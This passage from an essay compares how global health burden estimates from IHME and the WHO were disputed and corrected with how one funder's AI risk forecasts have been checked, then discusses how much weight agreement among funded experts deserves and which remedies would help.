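If a condition has a weight of 0.3, ten years with it count as three lost years. The original version also discounted future years by 3 per cent a year and gave less weight to years lived in childhood and old age. With discounting alone, a death 60 years early counts as about 28 lost years instead of 60.

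The new measure made mental illness and road accidents look much more important than they had in death statistics. The WHO used it in 2000 to help rank countries' health systems. Countries near the bottom complained. Tichenor and Sridhar (2020) note in *Metric partnerships* that critics saw both a pro-market ideology and a Marxist one.

Researchers objected that Murray and Lopez had filled large gaps in the data with modelling, and they disputed the discounting and the weights. The first severity weights came from a panel of health professionals, mostly from rich countries, according to Abdi, Bashir and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*. The study's leaders took new severity weights from surveys of the general public for the version published in 2012. By then they had also dropped the discounting and the age weights. Some of these corrections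 took almost 20 years. The new weights are also disputed, because a household survey in Cape Town produced significantly different ones.

The corrections took so long partly because the questions were about values. More accurate death counts couldn't settle whether a year of a child's life should matter less than a year of an adult's, so the critics had to persuade Murray and Lopez or wait for the next edition.

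### The Gates Foundation and its rival estimates

Murray worked at the WHO for several years and left in 2003. He then argued that an independent body should produce the world's health statistics, because the WHO departments that made the estimates were also judged by them. In 2007 the Gates Foundation gave $105 million over ten years to set up the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, with Murray in charge. The foundation gave another $279 million in 2017.

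This solved one conflict of interest but created another. *In the eye of the beholder* describes the institute as mainly producing the data that the foundation needs to choose its investments. Abdi and colleagues call the arrangement a "structural circularity" because the foundation pays for the estimates, then uses them to choose programmes and judge their results. Open Philanthropy's use of its own staff's timelines was circular in much the same way.

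The WHO was a partner in IHME's first big study. Nine of the 15 core team members, including Mathers, came from outside IHME. Around 2011 and 2012, five of the nine withdrew because IHME wouldn't show them the primary data or involve them in crucial decisions about methods. The WHO refused to endorse the results, some of which differed greatly from its own or those of other UN agencies.

| Estimate | IHME | WHO or another UN body |
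|---|---|---|
| Malaria deaths, 2010 | 1.24 million | 655,000 |
| Pneumonia deaths under age 5, 2010 | 850,000 | 1.4 million |
| Deaths at ages 5 to 14, 2010 | 817,000 | 1.44 million |
| Tuberculosis cases in children, 2012–2013 | under 200,000 | 530,000 |

Outsiders could test some of these numbers. Health services had already reported about 350,000 cases of childhood tuberculosis in 2012, so IHME's figure for the following year was almost certainly too low. Later survey data on deaths at ages 5 to 14 was much closer to the UN's figure. A WHO meeting of malaria experts traced the extra adult deaths to the way IHME interpreted "verbal autopsies", in which interviewers ask a family about the dead person's symptoms. IHME's next malaria estimate, 855,000 deaths for 2013 according to *The World Health Organization and global health estimates*, was closer to the WHO's but still well above it.

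The pneumonia figures worried the Gates Foundation because it cared particularly about childhood diseases that vaccines can prevent. It brought the two sides together at a meeting, where participants recommended running both groups' methods with different kinds of data left out. According to Mathers, this never happened because IHME would not share its data or software.

The disputed estimates did not all favour the foundation. A high malaria estimate strengthened the case for programmes it was paying for, but a low pneumonia estimate weakened the case for vaccines it also supported. If the money influenced the estimates, it did not simply raise them for the diseases the foundation prioritised.

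Mathers ran the WHO's side of this work from 2002 to 2018, so he is hardly neutral, but he is frank about his own organisation. Some WHO departments read the data in ways that made their programmes look successful or helped them raise money, and he had to have the figures revised. Governments also pressed him to change their numbers. The WHO was also not fully independent of the foundation, which had become the second-largest contributor to its budget.

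The institute's critics had more success when they had the power to reject its work. In 2018 the WHO tried to replace its own index of health coverage with one from IHME. A UN expert group rejected the change, saying the new index relied too much on modelling and too little on countries' own data. The World Bank considered using IHME's work for an index of human capital, then built its own index so that it would know where the numbers came from.

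In 2016 the WHO and IHME agreed on a reporting standard, and IHME began to publish more of its code and documentation. Mathers says outsiders still can't fully reproduce the results. In 2018 the two organizations agreed to work towards a single joint study. A joint study would spare health ministries from choosing between two sets of numbers, but it would also end the comparison that had exposed several of the errors.

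### Arata Kochi's "cartel"

In the year the Gates Foundation set up IHME, the WHO's malaria chief, Arata Kochi, complained to the organisation's director general about the foundation's effect on research. *Gates Foundation’s Influence Criticized* (New York Times, February 2008) reports that Kochi wrote that leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their funding was linked to that of others in the group. He thought each had an interest in protecting the others' work, so independent reviewers were becoming hard to find. He also feared the WHO would lose its role in setting policy, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008).

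The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008) puts the Gates Foundation's spending on malaria research at about $1.2 billion since 2000, compared with an average of $84 million a year in the 1990s. Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, denied that it held scientists captive and said it encouraged outside review.

Kochi also had a stake in the argument, because the foundation was a rival source of advice on malaria. Kochi's own numbers were not always reliable. Earlier that month, Kochi had told the same newspaper that child deaths in Zambia, Ethiopia and Rwanda had fallen by 50 to 60 per cent. GiveWell's *Malaria “success story” questioned* (2009) quotes the blog Aid Watch, which said those figures came from a dubious report and had since been discredited.

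There is better evidence that the foundation changed what malaria researchers worked on. After Bill and Melinda Gates called for eradicating malaria in 2007, the foundation put more emphasis on a vaccine that would stop people from passing the disease on but not from catching it, according to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research*. Such a vaccine makes much more sense for someone who expects eradication than for someone who only hopes to reduce deaths. But scientists can work on a donor's goal and still publish results the donor dislikes, so this shift does not establish Kochi's charge that they had stopped criticising one another. Testing that charge would require a record of who reviewed whose proposals and what they said.

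Kochi's salary didn't come from a foundation research grant, which made it easier for him to complain. Other critics could use estimates that other people had already made of each disease's burden. For example, Global Health Watch cites a 2009 comment by the editors of The Lancet that the foundation's grants did not match the diseases that burdened the poorest people.

### GiveWell and Good Ventures

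GiveWell ranks health programmes by how much good they do for the money, but most of the money it directs comes from outside donors. The largest is probably Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient Giving. On 30 November 2026, Reid announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) that the new commitments would bring the two organisations' total to $4.5 billion over three years: $1 billion for 2026, $1.5 billion for GiveWell's ordinary grants in 2027, and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028.

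Much of this money is for recommendations that GiveWell has not made yet. By the end of November, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of its recommendations for 2026, worth $373.4 million. One grant pays for more than 16 million mosquito nets in four Nigerian states, at a little under $4 a net. Another provides contraceptives, and GiveWell estimates that this grant is about 19 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark. Readers can dispute that estimate, but the donors have largely decided in advance to defer to GiveWell's judgment, and its record of nearly two decades justifies this. Reid calls its recommendations the "gold standard".

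Until now, GiveWell has recommended these grants and Coefficient Giving has funded them directly. The new malaria money will go to GiveWell, which will make the grants itself. Some will go through the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, but only to programmes that meet GiveWell's standard of cost-effectiveness. GiveWell will still have to satisfy its donor, but because it will both rank malaria programmes and award the grants, a charity that thinks GiveWell has miscalculated will have one fewer organisation to appeal to.

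Nick Laing, the charity head who found the stories in Rowe's essay hard to believe, has a different worry, that charities are taking on work outside their usual field to get GiveWell's money, and that they will do this work badly and neglect what they are good at. Laing doesn't name any charities, but the incentive is real. The new money will strengthen it, because Reid wants charities to hire staff and expand into new regions so that they can absorb larger grants. GiveWell's criteria have worked as intended if a charity gives up a weak programme for one that saves more lives. If a charity instead takes on a vaccination campaign it doesn't know how to run, people can check the results by counting the children it vaccinated.

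### How others corrected the analysis

Researchers could check IHME's tuberculosis figure against clinic reports, and they can compare places that got a programme with places that didn't. At Narangwal, about 70 of every 1,000 babies died in the villages with medical care, compared with about 130 in the villages without the project. Nobody can check Carlsmith's risk estimate in either way, because there has been no AI catastrophe to count and there is no second world without safety research to compare with ours. Researchers can test whether a safety technique makes a model behave better, but those tests don't measure how much the technique reduces the chance of a disaster by 2070.

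Forecasts of when AI will arrive are easier to check than estimates of its danger, and the correction to Cotra's growth rate took about as long as some corrections in global health. The funder's forecasts have therefore had some of the testing that health estimates get, but its estimates of the danger have had hardly any.

AI risk also has rival estimates, from superforecasters and surveys of AI researchers, but no public body comparable to the WHO regularly publishes its own probability of catastrophe. The WHO had a mandate from its member governments to publish figures for the same deaths year after year, and its staff could find out why estimates differed. The funder also helped pay for much of the rival AI forecasting. The Gates Foundation likewise helped fund the WHO, but the WHO got much of its money from governments.

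Governments could also refuse to use an estimate or a plan based on it. Many Latin American health ministries adopted only one or two of UNICEF's four measures, and the UN's experts kept IHME's coverage index out of official reports. AI safety grants need only the funder's and the recipient's agreement. Governments can reject the policies that grantees propose, but this doesn't directly affect which research gets funded or which risk estimate it assumes. The power to refuse isn't always useful, since some of the governments that pressed Mathers to change a statistic probably just disliked it. But it does at least mean that the people who made the estimate have to defend it to someone who isn't paid to agree.

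In one respect, the funder's AI research was easier to correct than IHME's health estimates. WHO statisticians spent years asking for data that IHME would not release, while Cotra and Carlsmith published the numbers behind their estimates. Someone with a better growth rate can put it into Cotra's model. But Carlsmith also gave a 40 per cent chance that safe AI will be much harder to build than unsafe AI, and anyone who doubts that number has no measured figure to replace it with.

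## How to weigh agreement when the author of the argument also pays

Someone who can't check Carlsmith's 40 per cent figure will naturally ask what better-informed people think of it. Many of those people learned the subject partly from reports like his, and some worked for organisations his employer funded. Their agreement is still evidence, but it's hard to tell how strong. Philosophers and economists have worked on this kind of problem for decades, mostly without thinking about AI.

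### Followers, copiers and checkers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman thought that siding with the one whom more experts support was riskier than it looks. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

He showed this with a short calculation. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim. Their agreement favours the claim by

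When a funder, X, argues for a claim and a researcher X pays, Y, agrees with it, the strength of the evidence from their shared belief is (chance that X believes it if true ÷ chance that X believes it if false) × (chance that Y agrees with X if true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if false).

The first ratio is the value of X's opinion alone, and the second is what Y's agreement adds. If Y always copies X, the second ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to follow X whether X is right or wrong.

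Y's agreement with X can add evidence in two ways. Y might reach the belief independently of X, for example by running a separate experiment. Or Y might listen to X's reasons, look for objections that X missed, and find that those objections fail. A grantee who read Carlsmith's report critically and came to agree with it would be doing the second.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Another philosopher, Jennifer Lackey, objects that someone who depends on another person's opinion may still have checked it first, or at least checked that the person was reliable.

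Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, replies that an extra opinion adds no evidence if an outsider could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already known. His main example is a logic exam in which Chad copies from Beth. Suppose Beth gets five out of six questions right, so the odds are 5 to 1 that any given answer is right. If Chad copies her blindly, the odds stay at 5 to 1. If he catches half her mistakes and never changes a right answer, his agreement raises them to 10 to 1. If he works alone and is as good as she is, it raises them to 25 to 1. Chad's agreement is therefore much stronger evidence when he checks Beth's answers than when he copies them, and much stronger again when he works alone.

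People's judgments can also be correlated when they have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by the way it struts, using a rule that is right 90 per cent of the time. If nobody misapplies the rule, a million verdicts on one chicken provide exactly as much evidence as one. Forecasters who all use the same wrong rate of algorithmic progress have a similar problem, whoever pays them.

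### How a crowd can rest on two opinions

Sensible people can also end up ignoring what they know. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a queue of people who each decide whether to adopt something. Each person has a private hint that is right more often than not, and can see the decisions of the people ahead but not their hints.

Ann goes first and follows her hint. Bob can work out Ann's hint from her decision. If his own hint points the other way, the two cancel out, and in this model he then follows his own. Suppose they both adopt. Carol now knows of two favourable hints, so she should adopt even if hers is unfavourable. Nobody can therefore infer her hint from her decision, so everyone behind her is in the same position, and the whole queue adopts because of the first two hints.

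Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an information cascade. Even when the hints are very unreliable, a cascade has begun by the 20th person more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If each hint is right 60 per cent of the time, the crowd settles on the right answer only about 69 per cent of the time, however long the queue. A hundred people who pooled their hints and went with the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

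Suppose the people in the queue are founders deciding whether to work on AI risk. Later founders can see which organisations exist and whom they hire, but not the doubts the earlier founders had. A large field could therefore rest on a few early judgments, even if nobody felt any pressure.

The solution is for people to publish their own judgments and reasons, as Carlsmith's reviewers did when they gave a probability for each premise and explained it. An exact probability also shows more about what someone believes than a decision to join or stay out. People can write down their estimates before they see anyone else's, as Ord's colleagues did at Oxford.

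Cascades are fragile because a little new public evidence can outweigh the two hints that started them. Timelines shortened suddenly after ChatGPT, but that isn't a clear sign of a cascade because the new evidence was strong.

### Funding that changes a field and nobody's mind

A crowd can go wrong in a cascade even when no money is involved. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows how money can mislead a field even when every scientist in it is honest.

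Their example is a group of heart drugs. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, but warned that the drugs sometimes made the problem worse. Lown's group judged drugs by whether patients survived, which took years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth, judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies mostly funded the quicker studies. When Robert Winkle, an early enthusiast, found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts.

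The researchers who kept their funding published more, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their measure of success became the standard. Then a large trial published in 1989 found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. But Morganroth had preferred the quicker measure before he worked with the companies, so their money hadn't changed his opinion.

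Holman and Bruner then simulated a community of 20 scientists comparing a treatment that works 50 per cent of the time with one that works 45 per cent of the time. Each scientist's methods make a treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is. A company funds those whose methods make the worse treatment look better than it is, which lets them run more trials. Their results influence colleagues, and newcomers tend to learn methods from the most productive scientists. All the scientists update their beliefs rationally, and funding doesn't affect how they do so. Even so, the company's money made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more money made this worse. The money had no such effect if all the scientists started with the same methods.

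Coefficient Giving has no drug to sell, and a simulation can't show how large the effect is in AI safety. But the effect only requires a funder to prefer some methods to others. Suppose the funder finds forecasts based on computing power more useful than forecasts based on economic history. It pays for more of them, and new researchers train with the people who make them. The researchers are sincere either way, but the money helps the field reach the truth sooner if these forecasts really are better and misleads the field if they are worse.

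This also makes it harder to use unfunded researchers as a comparison. By 1986 heart researchers without industry money were using the companies' preferred measure too. Anyone who surveyed both groups then might have found that they agreed, and wrongly concluded that the money had made no difference.

### What one endorsement is worth

Pressure, unlike this kind of selection, makes some people endorse a report whatever they think of it. A simple calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose a report is either sound, meaning that its evidence supports its conclusion, or unsound. A reader under no pressure would endorse a sound report with probability 0.8 and an unsound one with probability 0.3. One endorsement then favours soundness by

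0.8 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.7 to 1.

If half the grantees would endorse the report whether or not it is sound, a randomly chosen grantee endorses a sound report with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The ratio of these probabilities falls to about 1.4 to 1.

Unlike agreement, a dissent is as strong evidence as it would be if nobody were under pressure. Only the half of grantees who aren't under pressure ever dissent, so a grantee rejects a sound report with probability 0.1 and an unsound one with probability 0.35. A dissent therefore favors the report being unsound by 3.5 to 1.

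| Share who would endorse regardless | One endorsement (in favour) | One dissent (against) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| A quarter | 1.8 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Half | 1.4 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Three quarters | 1.2 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |

If half are under pressure, it takes almost four endorsements to balance one dissent.

The last column holds only if pressure never produces disagreement. It might, for example if some grantees criticise the funder to look independent, or if the funder rewards critics because they make it look open-minded. Suppose 40 per cent would endorse the report regardless of their views, 10 per cent would reject it regardless, and the other 50 per cent answer honestly. A dissent then counts only 2.25 to 1 against the report.

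Pressure can also make people keep quiet. If people might hide their doubts but would never praise a report they thought unsound, each endorsement keeps its full value of 2.7 to 1. But the missing dissents make the published opinions look too favourable. An outsider can learn very little from silence, because most people who say nothing about a report have never read it.

The calculation also assumes that pressure affects each grantee independently. Suppose that either all grantees would endorse the report whether or not it is sound, or all would judge it honestly, and that both are equally likely. Ten endorsements out of ten then favour soundness by only about 1.1 to 1, which is weaker evidence than a single endorsement. Ten honest readers would all endorse a sound report only about 11 per cent of the time, so unanimity mostly suggests pressure.

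If one of the ten dissented, that would rule out universal pressure, and the other nine endorsements would again count fully as evidence. So the critical reviews by Soares and Thorstad count against Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent, but they also make it more likely that grantees who agreed with him meant it.

### Why twenty opinions can be worth two

Agreement is good evidence of accuracy when people make independent and unbiased estimates, according to simulations in *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025). People who have all read the same report are not independent, so even their honest endorsements are not fully separate pieces of evidence.

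Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources a group of dependent ones is worth. If n people are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation r, the answer is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

Twenty people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.9 independent opinions (20 ÷ 10.5). Adding another 20 people of the same kind raises this only to 1.95, and no number of them could raise it above 2. But one equally accurate person whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add 1, if the reader weighted the opinions properly. Even at a correlation of 0.1, 20 people count as only about seven independent opinions.

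The 0.5 is an illustration. Real experts often agree closely, as Broomell and Budescu note in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* Thirteen managers' and salespeople's forecasts of the number of advertising pages in *Time* magazine had an average correlation of 0.60, and studies of sports and economic forecasters found correlations above 0.8. But these are correlations between opinions, and good forecasters agree partly because they are right. The formula needs the correlation between their mistakes, which nobody can calculate until the answers are known, and for a catastrophe by 2070 that could take decades.

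If the correlation between sources is unknown, the safest approach may be to ignore most of them. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) prove in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* that relying on the single best source gives the best guaranteed result for a choice between two actions when there are only two possibilities. This approach is very cautious because it protects against the worst possible correlation. Harder decisions can need several sources. In one of their examples, an investor does better by using one source for one asset and another for a second. A reader might similarly trust one person on when AI will arrive and another on whether it will be dangerous.

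Financial pressure is only one of the things that make opinions dependent. Suppose an investigation proved that 20 grantees had agreed with Cotra's 2020 forecast purely because they found it convincing. All 20 would still have accepted her rate of algorithmic progress, which was too slow, so their agreement wouldn't amount to 20 independent estimates of the date.

It would also restore evidence that the report had survived scrutiny. Suppose each of 20 readers has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a serious flaw and would report it. If they look in different places, the chance that at least one reports it is about 88 per cent, so it is reassuring if none of them does. If half of them would keep quiet, the chance falls to 65 per cent. If they all check the same few pages for the same mistakes, it could be as low as 10 per cent.

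In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) argues that independence is valuable because it brings more critical viewpoints to bear on a claim. An expert can be convinced by a colleague's reasons and still think independently, as long as they examine those reasons themselves. But statistical independence alone doesn't make a group reliable, because ten identical experts who decide separately are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. By Wright's standard, agreement among an economist, a machine learning engineer and a historian is better evidence for Carlsmith's argument than agreement among 20 people from the same training programme.

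### What a motive can and cannot show

The funder's staff had reasons to hope for certain answers, but that doesn't make any step in their reports false, and unpaid critics can also be wrong.

The essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* describes a sprinkler that runs for 10 per cent of the night and usually makes the pavement slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. If they also know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 per cent, and the time of day no longer matters. In the same way, an author's motive helps to predict whether an argument is good, but it stops mattering to someone who has examined the argument completely.

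Few people can check every argument in a 200-page report, so the author's motive still matters for whatever they haven't checked. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Someone who reads only the conclusion of a company's report should therefore give it less weight. But the difference doesn't show which reports were wrong, and companies may have sponsored studies mainly of drugs they expected to do well.

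A reader with limited time should start with the choices that could have changed the answer. In Cotra's forecast, a biased choice of weights would have affected the early years much more than the median. Carlsmith's total depends so heavily on the probabilities he assigned to the premises that a motive could have influenced it without his noticing.

The reader should also look for what the author left out, because checking every step won't reveal a missing one. Outside critics help most here, since someone who already expects governments to respond well to early accidents will notice if a report barely discusses that possibility.

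Readers can also check some predictions by waiting. Goldman points out that only an expert can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens. Carlsmith's estimate hasn't had this kind of test, so readers have to rely more on the reasons for it.

### What each remedy would fix

Funders and grantees could make agreement in the field more informative. The most common proposals deal with different problems, and several do nothing about the dependence that persuasion creates.

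| Remedy | Pressure to agree | Selection of people or methods | Errors from shared sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year grants not tied to conclusions | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
| Critics chosen by others | Reduces it for the critics | Widens the range of critics | Helps to find them |
| Anonymous surveys | Reveal some of it | No effect | No effect |
| Disclosure | Helps readers allow for it | Helps readers allow for it | Helps if people name their sources |
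| Separate research and grant staff | Reduces it somewhat | No effect | No effect |
| More funders | Reduces it | Depends on whom they fund | Depends on whom they fund |

**Multi-year grants** would make it safer to publish an unwelcome result. If they cut the share of grantees who would endorse a report regardless from half to a quarter, one endorsement would be 1.8-to-1 evidence for the report instead of 1.4-to-1. The pressure would probably return as renewal approached, and the funder would find it harder to stop funding bad work. The funder would also have good reason to drop a group that showed the group's own research was unnecessary. Promising a year's pay to any group that reached this conclusion would make it easier to publish.

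Critics chosen by someone other than the funder would do the most to catch shared errors. Open Philanthropy chose both Carlsmith's reviewers and their questions. An academic society or a known opponent could choose the critics instead and let them write their own questions. The funder could still pay them, provided it fixed the fee in advance and couldn't withhold it. Some outsiders would do a superficial job because they thought the subject silly, so whoever chose the critics would have to find people willing to spend weeks on it.

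Anonymous surveys can reveal views that people hide in public. They can't show whether money has changed what people sincerely believe, or detect the process that Holman and Bruner describe, in which nobody's beliefs change. Anonymity also prevents readers from judging a respondent's expertise or asking what they have read.

Disclosing funding takes little effort, and many people in the field already do it. But readers can't tell from "the funder pays my salary" whether the writer felt any pressure, and some will use it as an excuse to skip the argument. It might be more useful for writers to disclose whose work shaped their views. If 15 of 20 people admitted that their timelines came mainly from Cotra, readers would know not to count them as 15 independent forecasts.

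If different staff wrote a funder's reports and decided on its grants, a grantee could contradict a report's author without also contradicting the person who decides on its grant. Karnofsky did both jobs. Separating them would only partly help, because a grantmaker who believes a report will act on it whoever wrote it. The funder could at least stop a report's author from assessing applications from the report's critics. Moving the research to outside organisations separates the staff completely, but it also makes the authors grantees.

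More funders would give a dissenter other places to seek money, as long as the new funders don't depend on the same donor or advisers. But they won't necessarily correct a biased field. Holman and Bruner simulated a scientific community in which a company funded some of the research, then added an independent agency that funded the most productive scientists. This made the community less accurate, because the company's money had helped to make those scientists productive. The agency improved accuracy only when it ignored the work the company had paid for.

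A new AI safety funder that judged applicants by their papers, staff and reputation could make the same mistake, since Coefficient Giving's grants helped pay for all three. Ignoring all funded work would be wasteful because some of it is excellent, and the researchers who produced it would reasonably call this unfair. The funder could instead reserve part of its budget for people who have never had a Coefficient Giving grant, and judge them on their proposed method rather than their past output.
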